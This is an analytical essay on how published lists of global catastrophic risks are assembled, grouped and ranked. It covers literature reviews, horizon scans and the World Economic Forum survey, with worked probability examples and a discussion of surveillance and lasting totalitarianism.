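The fifth step was expert review, at two workshops in January 2014. Risk specialists met at the Future of Humanity Institute, and people from the financial sector met at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. The participants removed nothing and added global system collapse, meaning a breakdown of the world's economic and political systems. Seven of the coded sources had already mentioned system failure, but the risk did not clearly pass the impact filter. Pamlin and Armstrong concede that little research could yet verify its potential impact, and that further work was needed to establish which parts of the system could collapse with such a result. The participants overrode the written rule by deciding that there was enough research anyway. A reader repeating the procedure from the literature alone would probably end up with eleven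 risks.

The sixth step was the list of twelve risks: extreme climate change, nuclear war, global pandemic, ecological catastrophe, global system collapse, major asteroid impact, supervolcano, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI, unknown consequences and future bad global governance. Pamlin and Armstrong called it an initial list. They planned to add risks as new studies appeared and to drop any that people had reduced so much that they no longer met the criteria.

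### Three grounds for leaving a risk out

Pamlin and Armstrong rejected risks for one or more of three reasons: the impact was too limited, there were no effective countermeasures, or another entry already covered the risk. They give twelve examples of rejected risks, with the reasons for each.

Chemical pollution was excluded for limited impact, despite acknowledged and growing concern about chemicals that build up in people and wildlife, interfere with hormones, or cause cancer. The exclusion is easy to defend if the criterion is two billion quick deaths, since pollution would take about 146 years to kill that many people even at Cribb's figure of 13.7 million deaths a year. But the other criterion is two billion people negatively affected, and air pollution alone probably harms more people than that to some degree, which makes the exclusion hard to defend. The Council has no such threshold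 and gives "global poisoning" a full entry.

Pamlin and Armstrong excluded population growth because they thought that no plausible population would directly harm humanity on the necessary scale, and that other entries already covered the indirect damage. They accepted that more people would strain resources and make climate change and ecological catastrophe more likely, and moved the subject to a chapter on underlying trends, alongside poverty and technological development. The Council lists the overexpansion of population and cities as one of its ten threats. Both groups think population growth makes other dangers worse, and they disagree largely about whether a risk driver should have its own entry. Pamlin and Armstrong similarly excluded resource depletion, another of the Council's ten, in 2015 because they thought conflict over resources would threaten humanity on a large scale only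 through system collapse or bad governance.

A nearby gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from a dying or merging star, easily meets the impact criterion. Pamlin and Armstrong rejected it because nobody could do anything useful about it, adding that it was extremely improbable and that humanity would be unlikely to survive it. The Council also leaves it out, because Cribb wanted only self-inflicted threats. That rule also excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes, which Pamlin and Armstrong included in 2015 because people can prepare for them.

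The rule about countermeasures makes sense in a report meant to prompt action. It also means that the twelve risks were not chosen for their size alone, so a danger left off the list could still be serious.

Of the grounds for filtering out a risk, overlap with another risk leaves the most to the authors' discretion. Pamlin and Armstrong used it to put severe solar flares under system collapse and dangerous physics experiments under unknown consequences. They kept synthetic biology separate from pandemics, although an engineered virus would also spread as a disease. They also gave AI its own entry, although much of the harm that people fear from it would come through war, disease or bad government. If they had applied the rule to technology as strictly as they did to population growth, which they removed, the list could have had no technology entries.

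### A catalogue, a survey and a horizon scan

Tähtinen and colleagues (2024) tried to list essentially every future crisis that societies could face. According to *What could go wrong?*, an online review that collects lists of catastrophes, they examined 1,714 documents, interviewed 54 experts and arrived at 153 possible crises: 34 political, 32 environmental, 31 technological, 25 social, cultural or health-related, 23 economic and 8 legal. The list includes a lack of broadband access as well as pandemics and several kinds of war, so a crisis did not have to be large to be included. Uncontrolled AI is classed as a technological crisis and an established surveillance society as a political one. The examples in *What could go wrong?* include neither biotechnology nor nanotechnology, but they are only a sample of the 153.

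A catalogue like this is useful for checking whether a shorter list has missed something, but not for deciding which of the 153 entries could threaten civilisation.

Stauffer and colleagues kept ten of the 302 hazards in the United Nations catalogue: volcanic gases and aerosols, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, hazards from internet-connected devices, international armed conflict, and environmental damage from conflict. None of the catalogue's nine extraterrestrial hazards, which include near-Earth objects, is among the ten. Including algal blooms but not asteroids is hard to accept as a judgement about which could do more harm.

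Part of the explanation may be that a hazard's share of "yes" answers could rest on as few as five people. If 55% of all specialists believed that a hazard could escalate into a global catastrophe, five of them picked at random would still all say yes about one time in twenty:

$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05$$

All 26 people who judged armed conflict agreed about it, which would have about a 5% chance of happening if 89% of all specialists held that view. A hazard that few people judged can therefore score 100% partly by luck. The numbers of answers also show that not all respondents judged every hazard. If specialists mostly answered about their own subjects, a high score could reflect how seriously they take their own work.

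Stauffer and colleagues list AI and climate change as drivers, separate from the ten hazards. They do not list biotechnology as its own entry, but they discuss engineered pathogens under deadly pandemics and again as something that AI could make easier to produce. Nanotechnology is neither a listed hazard nor a driver.

In a horizon scan, experts propose, discuss and vote on little-noticed future issues. Dal Prá and colleagues (2024) ran one on global catastrophic risk with 32 scientists, one of whom wrote the review *What could go wrong?*. According to that review, the scientists submitted 96 issues they thought were receiving too little attention and kept the 15 that a majority considered most important.

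AI appears throughout the 15 items, in nuclear weapons systems, arms races over bioengineering, autonomous weapons and the production of convincing falsehoods. The list omits loss of control over a superhuman system, the danger that ÓhÉigeartaigh ties most directly to extinction. Biotechnology appears only in combination with AI, which the scientists thought was making biological weapons easier to develop. The list has a separate item for surveillance states but none for nanotechnology.

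| Procedure | Starting material | Result | AI | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 178 books and reports, 34 coded candidates | 12 risks | Own entry | Own entry, as synthetic biology | Own entry |
| Tähtinen and colleagues | 1,714 documents, 54 experts | 153 crises | A technological crisis | Not among the published examples above | Not among the published examples above |
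| Stauffer and colleagues | 302 hazards | 10 hazards, 2 drivers | Driver | Within pandemics | Absent |
| Dal Prá and colleagues | 96 issues from 32 scientists | 15 issues | Several specific uses | Combined with AI | Absent |

Another method starts with imagined futures. In a foresight study, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024) used weak signals, or early hints of change, to describe several future worlds. The researchers identified 40 risks in these worlds and grouped them into ten clusters. Experts then assessed the risks in a Delphi survey, in which participants usually answer in several rounds and see the group's previous answers. They judged only three of the 40 potentially existential.

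### Who takes part

All of these procedures depend on people from a fairly small circle. Pamlin and Armstrong name 23 people who attended the workshops or helped in other ways. Seven of them had posts at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked and one of the workshops was held. One of the seven was Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of atomically precise manufacturing. It makes sense to consult knowledgeable people, and nothing suggests that anyone pushed a favourite subject, but review by colleagues is a weak check on Pamlin and Armstrong's assumptions. If the workshops had included the health and ecology specialists from the Commission for the Human Future, someone might well have asked why chemical pollution was missing.

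The wider field has the same problem. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,437 documents in a bibliographic database that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, and groups them by the references they share. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% of the publications in the relevant groups. About three quarters of the authors were men, judging by first names, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman. Many of those ten worked at four institutes. A team that recruits experts from this literature will hear little from countries where food shortages or weak governments might seem more urgent.

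The same people also appear at several stages. Baum, who led the 2015 literature review, is one of the two most prolific authors that Jehn and colleagues identify, and his institute's directory helped the team decide which organisations to consult. Lalitha Sundaram co-wrote both the United Nations briefing and the review by Jehn and colleagues. Florian Jehn and Constantin Arnscheidt worked on both that review and the horizon scan. This is normal in a young field, but it means that when two lists agree, many of the same people may have worked on both.

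### What publication counts measure

Counting publications measures how much people write about a danger, even though it looks more objective than asking a panel. Researchers write more about a subject when it is frightening, new, in the news or funded. Jehn and colleagues found that in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other group fell or stayed level. They suggest that researchers had switched subjects. Anyone who ranked risks by that year's output would have moved pandemics up, although the additional papers had not changed the long-run danger from an engineered virus.

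Selecting risks by the attention they receive can also leave out an old danger. Jehn and colleagues found large groups of documents on AI and climate change but no separate group on nuclear war, which people have studied for about as long as climate change. This may be because nuclear specialists do not use the phrases in the database search. Baum's team had the same difficulty with search terms a decade earlier, and chose "global catastrophe" to try to reach beyond Bostrom's readers.

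The numbers behind such counts are often small. In the 2015 exercise, 13 sources mentioned nanotechnology and 11 mentioned AI. *What could go wrong?* summarises a similar, later count by Sepasspour (2023), which covered 31 books and seven reports. The eight risks mentioned most often were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. Nanotechnology was no longer among them. The two counts don't show whether the danger had receded or authors had moved on to other topics.

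Counting publications on each risk is still useful. Specialists often write about a danger because they have found good reasons to worry, and a count can reveal a whole subject that a panel has overlooked. Counting is more reliable for finding candidate risks than for choosing between them, and Pamlin and Armstrong used it mostly to find them.

### Lists made from earlier lists

Snowballing finds publications that other publications cite. If the author of a later list copied entries from an earlier one, counting both lists means counting the copied entries as independent support. Pamlin and Armstrong partly avoided this by counting each risk at most once for Bostrom, who had three publications in the set, and at most once for the World Economic Forum, which had ten. They did not correct for other authors who had borrowed from Bostrom.

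A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose that $n$ lists are correlated with one another to the same degree, $\rho$, which is 0 when their authors choose independently and 1 when they all copy. The lists then carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If 13 lists had a correlation of 0.5, a value invented for illustration, they would be equivalent to 13 divided by 7, or fewer than two, independent lists. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce them to about six.

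The team checked the literature against the work of organisations to find omissions, but the two sources were not independent. The team found many of the organisations through the literature and shortlisted them partly by how often other organisations referred to them. It also recorded each organisation's work under the 34 headings it had drawn from the publications. A danger that no author had yet written about would have had no heading, so this step was better suited to confirming the list than to extending it. The workshops were more likely to find something new because people could propose anything, but their one addition was a subject that the literature had already mentioned.

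### When novelty decides

Horizon scans are a sensible way to avoid copying other lists, because the organisers ask for risks those lists have missed. But this leaves out well-known dangers, however large they are. The 15 issues from Dal Prá and colleagues include collisions between satellites but not asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes or natural pandemics. Nuclear war appears only through the use of AI in weapons systems. The 32 scientists were looking for neglected issues, so their list doesn't show that they thought satellite debris more dangerous than a pandemic. It also has no general entry on AI takeover, probably because researchers already write so much about it.

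The number 15 does not measure how many neglected dangers there are, either. In the same year, Sutherland, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024*, also reduced 96 issues to 15, and William Sutherland worked on both scans. The conservation scientists chose issues that were new to their field or marked a large change, for better or worse, including ways to make high-protein food from air. An issue can drop out of such a scan from one year to the next because it has become familiar, even if the risk has grown.

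## How risks are grouped and split, and where surveillance goes

After choosing which dangers to include, a list-maker has to decide which to group together and which to list separately. This can change which danger ranks first, even if the estimates stay the same.

### Bundling and rank

Suppose a list-maker gives AI a 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, biotechnology 4%, nanotechnology 2%, surveillance 1% and climate change 6%. These figures are invented. As five separate entries, climate change comes first. Now suppose the list-maker combines the four technologies, as the Council does. The probability of the combined entry is the chance that at least one of the four catastrophes happens. If they are independent, so that one catastrophe makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of avoiding all four is the product of the chances of avoiding each, and the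 combined risk is the remainder:

$$1 - (0.95 \times 0.96 \times 0.98 \times 0.99) \approx 0.115$$

The technology entry now ranks first at 11.5%, nearly twice the figure for climate change. Surveillance, which ranked last at 1%, is now part of that entry, and a reader who sees only the heading cannot tell how little it contributes.

Independence is a strong assumption for technologies that develop together. A shared cause seems more likely. Suppose none of the four catastrophes can happen unless governments fail to regulate technology, which has a 10% chance. Suppose also that such a failure gives AI a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, biotechnology 40%, nanotechnology 20% and surveillance 10%, independently of one another. Each technology keeps its original overall probability, but the combined figure falls:

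$$0.10 \times \left[1 - (0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9)\right] \approx 0.078$$

| How the four catastrophes are related | Combined probability | Rank against climate change at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| At most one can happen | 12% | First |
| Independent | 11.5% | First |
| Shared cause with a 10% chance | 7.8% | First |
| The other three happen only if the AI catastrophe does | 5% | Second |

The poor oversight that the Council complains of is one such shared cause. The more it matters, the less the other three technologies add to the figure for AI alone.

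Splitting has the opposite effect. If the list-maker divided climate change into crop failure and lethal heat, at about 3% each, AI would come first at 5% without any bundling. No natural unit of risk settles how broad an entry should be, but the decision a list is meant to inform can help. If one regulator could halve all four technology risks, anyone deciding whether to fund it would want the combined figure, which would fall from 11.5% to 5.9% if the risks were independent. If each technology needed its own regulator, the separate figures would be more useful.

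The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours regrouped its list of risks in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). To simplify the presentation, it merged the entry on nuclear weapons into the one on great power conflict. It also replaced "risks of stable totalitarianism", which it had listed as an emerging challenge, with an entry on AI-enabled power grabs near the top. The two entries overlapped, but the new one focused on AI and included small groups that might take control without creating a totalitarian state.

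Regrouping only partly explains the higher place, since 80,000 Hours also chose the scenarios it thought most likely to be severe and urgent. But how a problem is defined directly affects its rank, because 80,000 Hours favours problems that few people are working on. The later profile, *Extreme power concentration*, counts many people working on concentrated power in general and only a few dozen working on the kind that AI could cause. The narrower definition makes the problem look more neglected. In the older profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the estimates vary even more with what is counted. It says that 80,000 Hours knew of nobody who worked only on stable totalitarianism, puts spending on somewhat related problems at $10 million to $100 million, and notes that one could also count much of NATO's military spending of almost $1.2 trillion.

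### One virus under four headings

If a terrorist group used AI to design a virus and released it, the resulting pandemic would fit under biotechnology, pandemics, weapons of mass destruction or AI misuse. A list-maker who includes it in more than one of these categories and then adds up the entries will count the same event more than once.

The figures in this example are invented. The engineered pandemic has a 3% chance, and the middle column shows everything else that each entry covers. For simplicity, at most one of the catastrophes can happen, so their probabilities can be added.

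| Entry | Without the engineered pandemic | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Pandemics | 1% | 4% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 2% | 5% |
| AI misuse | 1% | 4% |

The true total is 7.5%, made up of 3% for the engineered pandemic and 4.5% for everything else. Adding up the last column gives 16.5% because the engineered pandemic appears in it four times. Putting the pandemic under only one heading corrects the total, but that heading then ranks first, so a list-maker could make any of the four the leading danger by choosing where to put it.

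Published lists would put the imaginary virus in different places. The contents of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Annual Report* (2023) place biological warfare under weapons of mass destruction, with separate chapters on pandemics and AI. In 2015 the foundation gave synthetic biology its own entry. According to Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of Potential Causes of Human Extinction*, Ord separates engineered pandemics from natural ones because he thinks most of the danger from pandemics is human-made. The virus fits two entries in the current version of 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, one on pandemics, which mentions that AI may make biological weapons easier to create, and another on malicious actors who use AI to create catastrophic weapons.

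A list-maker can avoid this by stating a rule for assigning scenarios. One rule is to group by agent, meaning whoever or whatever causes the harm. The virus would then go with terrorism, and an accidental release of the same virus with laboratory accidents. This helps police and laboratory inspectors, but obscures that both cases would need the same vaccines and hospital beds. The rule is also hard to apply when nobody knows where an outbreak came from.

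Grouping risks by mechanism, meaning how the harm happens, puts the virus with every other contagious disease. Health ministries would find this convenient, but it hides the difference between preventing an attack and preventing an infection from spreading out of a farm, which require different institutions. Grouping by outcome sorts risks by whether they would lead to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a disaster from which people recover. This shows what is at stake but almost nothing about how to prevent it, and the same virus could belong in any of the three groups depending on how well governments responded.

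*Taking stock of systems for organizing existential and global catastrophic risks*, a review in the journal Global Policy, recommends grouping risks by their consequences when the aim is to set priorities, by their sources or causes when the aim is prevention and mitigation, and by the processes through which they develop and interact with human systems when the aim is to plan response and resilience. A list meant for all these purposes needs more than one set of headings. To avoid double counting, its makers could count each scenario under one main heading and refer to it under the others.

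### Classifying by what fails

A scenario can also have several labels at once. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes each scenario by which critical system fails, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form.

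The critical systems form a hierarchy. The lowest level consists of physical systems, such as a stable supply of sunlight, and the chemical cycles that support life. Cells, organs and whole organisms depend on these. Ecosystems and sociotechnological systems, which include food supply and health care, are higher still. Harm can spread through global natural processes, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through replicators, which copy themselves. Prevention can fail in individuals, in relations between them, in institutions, or beyond any single institution, for example when states cannot agree on a treaty.

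In a major asteroid strike, prevention would fail for lack of technology to deflect the asteroid. The harm would spread through dust in the atmosphere, and the critical system would be food production, which would fail without sunlight. Avin and colleagues map eight example scenarios, including an engineered pathogen and weaponised AI. The table shows how their categories can apply to these two.

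| Question | Engineered pathogen | Weaponised AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which critical system fails? | The human body, then health care and food supply if too many workers are ill | Electricity, water, health and security systems |
| How does the harm spread? | A biological replicator travels through transport networks, air or water | An attack travels through digital networks, possibly as self-copying code |
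| Why does prevention fail? | Careless researchers, understaffed laboratories, weak international monitoring | Rushed military deployment, poor security, no agreed limits between states |

Both scenarios can involve something that copies itself and moves through human networks, so some precautions could apply to both. Avin and colleagues include limiting the spread of risky technologies among the strategies they consider. That gives the Council's grouping some support, at least for AI and biotechnology. But the two scenarios damage different systems first, and closing airports would do little against a computer worm.

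The classification is most useful where dangers with different causes do the same damage. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so food that grows without sunlight would help in all three cases. A list with one entry per cause does not show this shared remedy. Avin and colleagues add that a strategy useful against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, since its cost and effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

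Their third question separates scenarios that the first two group together. They use a single "natural pandemic" scenario, but point out that neglected monitoring of animal diseases and a laboratory accident are very different ways for one to start. They also draw a lesson from the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the industry's regulators were also responsible for promoting it. A government that regulated AI while wanting its own companies to lead the field could have the same conflict of interest.

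The main headings alone give 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations, and Avin and colleagues hope the unfamiliar ones will lead researchers to dangers nobody has considered. They do not try to fill in the whole grid. The categories also overlap, so adding up risks across them would again count some twice. Surveillance fits this framework as badly as it fits the model of stresses and triggers, because a police state can keep the food supply and hospitals working well.

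### The places where surveillance appears

List-makers disagree about what kind of danger surveillance is. The Council treats it as a technology. Tähtinen and colleagues treat an "established surveillance society" as a political crisis and, according to *What could go wrong?*, put it in the same subgroup as the overthrow of governments. They list loss of individual liberty separately, as a legal crisis. In the horizon scan's item on "supercharged surveillance states", facial recognition, biometrics and social media monitoring could lock societies into lasting control. They could also leave citizens with less agency and so less able to respond to other emergencies, which makes surveillance a risk driver.

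In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong list mass surveillance as one of five factors they thought would shape the risk of future bad global governance. They included under that heading both failing to solve major solvable problems, such as absolute poverty, and making matters worse, for instance by building a global totalitarian state. 80,000 Hours now mentions surveillance under power concentration, as one way a small group could entrench its rule.

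The heading a list puts surveillance under affects which remedies come to mind. Restricting cameras, databases and software is the obvious response if surveillance is listed as a technology, but courts and elections matter more if it is listed as a failure of government, since the same cameras are less dangerous when voters can remove the government that runs them.

### How a regime could last

The argument for including surveillance is that it could make a terrible society permanent. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock humanity into: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. The third could happen without anyone dying, but people and all later generations would be unable to change their society.

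Ord further divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, as Pablo (2023) explains in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most or all want a desired one. Surveillance matters most in enforced dystopias, where rulers must control people who would otherwise resist.

Past totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people, but none lasted for more than a century or so. Bryan Caplan, an economist who wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for a book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, asks in Econlib's *What the Future Holds* whether they were bound to be short-lived. He thinks totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk if such regimes inevitably collapse, but is one of the most important if they collapsed through bad luck or mistakes that later rulers could avoid.

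Caplan identifies succession as the main obstacle to lasting totalitarian rule. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. A regime needs successors who share its beliefs, but as long as freer countries exist, it must also expose those successors to outside ideas or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps solve the succession problem as the main technological danger.

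80,000 Hours describes three forces that have ended such regimes, and how technology could weaken each:

- Foreign competition would matter less if one state gained a decisive military lead through AI.
- Internal resistance would be harder to organise under constant surveillance, and autonomous weapons would not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do.
- Succession would matter less if a dictator could instruct an AI system to pursue the same goals indefinitely, with error correction and spare copies to prevent those goals from changing.

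Surveillance mainly affects the second force, although a dominant state could also use it to watch for rivals developing new weapons. A regime that relied on surveillance without solving the other two might be cruel but still collapse when its leader died or lost a war. "Lasting totalitarianism" is therefore a better name for the entry than "universal surveillance", which is one of its drivers. New technology could also help resistance movements, for example by making it easier for them to share information.

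In its profile of stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours makes a rough estimate for the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries to achieve it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds:

$$0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 \approx 0.003$$

That is about 0.3%, and the organisation says it is very uncertain about all three inputs. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly over ten centuries, this is about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. They cover slightly different events, because the organisation also includes a regime that permanently controls only one large country.

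Caplan's estimate depends heavily on the number of countries. It falls to 0.1% if that number does not decrease over the thousand years, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Since almost all of his 5% must come from futures with a single country, these figures imply that he gave such a future about a one-in-five chance. For a reader who considers a world state much less likely, the overall estimate would be correspondingly lower.

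### Comparing a dystopia with deaths

Pamlin and Armstrong included bad global governance in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, but they also gave a good objection to ranking it. They wrote that there is no impartially obvious way to rank continued poverty and global totalitarianism against billions of deaths or the collapse of civilisation. Deaths can be counted, at least in principle, but people don't agree on how many would be as bad as a world without freedom. Pablo points out that what counts as a dystopia can also vary with the moral theory someone holds. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review avoids these difficulties by considering only existential risks that could lead to extinction, setting aside what he calls "more esoteric dystopian scenarios".

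One reply is that existential catastrophes are so bad that the differences between them hardly matter. *Total existential risk*, another entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes comparisons that assume such risks differ in probability but not in severity. If, for example, a future in which humanity fulfils its potential is worth 1,000 units, extinction 0, and a lasting dystopia between −10 and 10, then extinction loses 1,000 units and the dystopia loses between 990 and 1,010. People could disagree about the dystopia's value and still give it almost the same weight as extinction, so only the probabilities would affect the ranking.

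This reply works only for someone who places enormous value on the distant future. Suppose a person cares only about people alive today, and values an ordinary life at 10 units, a life under permanent surveillance at 4 and death at 0. Dystopia is then a loss of 6 units per person and extinction a loss of 10. Valuing life under surveillance at 1 or 8 instead would change the loss from dystopia to 9 or 2. The reply also fails if the dystopia contains great suffering. If a good future is worth 1,000 units, extinction 0 and the dystopia −1,000, the dystopia is twice as great a loss as extinction, and probability alone would understate its importance.

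The objection is stronger against giving lasting totalitarianism an exact rank than against listing it, because a list-maker can report deaths and loss of freedom separately and let readers weigh them. Leaving it out is also a value judgement, since loss of freedom then counts only if it kills people.

### Surveillance as a safeguard

Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument further complicates where to list surveillance, because it suggests that surveillance could prevent other catastrophes. In a 2019 paper, he considered the possibility that any new technology has some chance of destroying the world. If a technology let a small group do so, ordinary policing might come too late, and avoiding disaster might require preventive policing and global governance. 80,000 Hours thinks it is a mistake to read the paper as a call for a global surveillance state, because its conclusion depends on the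 world being vulnerable in this way.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends political liberty and technological progress against the argument. Part of the usual case for liberty is that it encourages progress, and that part is weaker if progress carries a large risk of catastrophe. In the discussion of the essay, its author accepts that Bostrom claims only a "pro-tanto" reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh, but rejects this narrower claim too.

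The trade-off has a simple form. Let $v$ be the chance that some future invention would destroy civilisation without universal surveillance, $s$ the chance that surveillance would prevent this, and $t$ the extra chance of lasting totalitarianism that it would create. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, and ignoring the small chance of both, surveillance reduces the total risk when

$$v \times s > t$$

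With $v$ at 10% and $s$ at 50%, surveillance prevents five percentage points of risk. On this measure, it is worthwhile if $t$ is 3% but harmful if $t$ is 8%. If effective surveillance required a single world state, Caplan's figures would put $t$ at about 25% over a thousand years, which is the difference between his estimates for a world with one country and a world where the number of countries doesn't fall. Even perfect surveillance would then reduce the total risk only if $v$ were above 25% over the same period, which someone convinced by Bostrom's hypothesis might believe. The calculation leaves out the everyday harm that surveillance would do to people without leading to permanent totalitarianism.

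More limited monitoring could keep some of the benefit with less of the danger. Checking farm animals for new diseases and inspecting laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens do not require watching the whole population. For AI, 80,000 Hours suggests that countries might eventually share institutions that monitor where developers are building advanced systems and can perhaps shut those systems down remotely. It also warns that a totalitarian government could capture these institutions.

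## Ranking by opinion survey

Once a list-maker has chosen and grouped the entries, one way to score them is to survey a large panel. The result depends heavily on the question. Two surveys published on 14 January 2026 placed AI very differently. The insurer Allianz (2026) ranked it second among risks to business, up from tenth a year earlier. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked it 30th out of 33 global risks over the next two years but 5th over the next ten.

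### How the World Economic Forum scores risks

The Forum surveyed its network of business people, academics, officials and campaigners between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing apparent duplicates, responses that took less than two minutes, and responses that answered only the questions about the respondent.

All respondents worked from the same list of 33 risks, although they could nominate one they thought was missing. The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. It does not say what proportion is significant, and the list includes labour shortages and online harms as well as nuclear weapons. The list's threshold for harm is much lower than a tenth of humanity.

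Two questions produce the main rankings. For the year ahead, respondents chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2026, and the Forum counted the votes. For the longer periods, they estimated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The Forum meant severity to cover effects on people, the economy and environmental resources worldwide. If $s_i$ is the score that respondent $i$ gives and $n$ people rate the risk, its severity score is the simple average:

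$$\bar{s} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_n}{n}$$

Everyone's score counts equally, whatever they know about the subject. In total, 1,105 people rated at least one risk over at least one of the two periods.

### Where the four technologies fall

AI has its own entry, while the Forum combines surveillance with censorship. Biotechnology is one example under "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", along with quantum computing, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces. Biological weapons share an entry with chemical and nuclear ones. The last column of the table gives the ten-year ranks from the previous edition, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025).

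| Entry | Likeliest crisis in 2026 | Severity over 2 years | Severity over 10 years | Severity over 10 years, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 8th (4% of respondents) | 30th | 5th | 6th |
| Frontier technologies | 30th (under 1%) | 33rd | 25th | 23rd |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd (1%) | 28th | 20th | 19th |
| Censorship and surveillance | 28th (1%) | 14th | 15th | 14th |

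The Forum once listed nanotechnology separately but no longer does. Respondents worried about it could have considered it when rating frontier technologies, although the definition of that category does not mention it.

An engineered virus could fall under three entries: frontier technologies, which includes misuse of biotechnology; biological weapons and hazards, which includes attacks and laboratory accidents; and infectious diseases, which includes man-made pathogens. Infectious diseases ranks 27th over two years and 22nd over ten. Respondents gave it a single score covering everything from drug-resistant infections to a designed pandemic, so none of the three ranks measures their concern about engineered pandemics in particular.

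Surveillance is the only one of the four entries whose rank barely changes with the time horizon. One likely reason is that the Forum defines it as observation or suppression of information that significantly infringes people's rights, which already happens in many countries. A ten-year horizon also leaves out most of the harm a permanent police state would do.

### From 30th to 5th in the same survey

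The same people scored the risks over two years and over ten in the same few weeks, so AI's move from 30th to 5th reflects the longer horizon, not a rise since the previous year. Their average score for AI was 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten, and no other risk climbed as many places between the two horizons. The 2025 edition had the same pattern, with AI 31st over two years and 6th over ten, so AI rose by one place on each ranking between editions. The rise that Allianz recorded, from tenth to second, was between annual surveys.

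The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) offers two explanations for AI's low short-term rank. Respondents may think the harms of AI are still fairly distant, or they may count them under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Misinformation ranks second over two years, and if respondents had AI-generated falsehoods in mind when they rated it, AI's 30th place understates how much they already worry about AI. The Forum asked respondents to score severity but not to give reasons, so its data don't show which explanation is right.

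AI ranked 8th for 2026 but 30th over a period that includes 2026, probably because the two rankings used different formats. For the 2026 ranking, each respondent voted for a single risk, and four per cent of the 1,302 respondents, or about 52 committed people, were enough to put AI 8th. The other ranking averaged about 1,100 scores, so 52 people had little effect on it.

The Forum used a third format in a separate survey, asking over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to choose the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in three countries and in the top five in 20. The main panel had ranked AI 30th over the same two-year period, but the business leaders were a different group and were judging threats to their own countries.

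### What an average severity score leaves out

Suppose that everyone rates risk A at 5, while a fifth of respondents rate risk B at 7 and the rest rate it at 3. The averages are

$$\bar{s}_A = 5 \qquad \bar{s}_B = 0.2 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.8$$

so A ranks well above B. On the Forum's ten-year ranking, a score of 5 would fall somewhere between 5th and 19th place, and 3.8 would fall below 19th.

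Whether A really is worse depends on what the numbers mean. Suppose each step on the scale stands for ten times as many deaths, with 3 meaning 10,000, 5 meaning a million and 7 meaning 100 million. If every respondent is equally likely to be right, the expected toll of A is a million deaths, and the expected toll of B is

$$0.2 \times 100{,}000{,}000 + 0.8 \times 10{,}000 \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

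B is then about twenty times worse, despite its lower score. Averaging treats the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which is a poor fit for catastrophes because their death tolls can differ by factors of thousands.

The average would be a better guide if the worried fifth had misunderstood the risk than if they were the only people on the panel who had studied it. Readers can't tell from a published average of 3.8 which is the case, or even that respondents disagreed. The Forum also prints the full spread of scores for some of the risks it discusses at length, including AI, and readers can learn more from that than from the rank.

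The scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who gives a deep recession 7 cannot score human extinction any higher. Two dangers can therefore get the same score even if the world would recover from only one of them. The Forum comes closest to asking about catastrophe in a question on the general outlook, where 8% of respondents chose "global catastrophic risks looming" for the next two years and 19% for the next ten. Their answers do not show which risk they had in mind. When the Forum repeated the question for each category of risk, respondents were least gloomy about technology, even though AI was 5th on the ten-year ranking.

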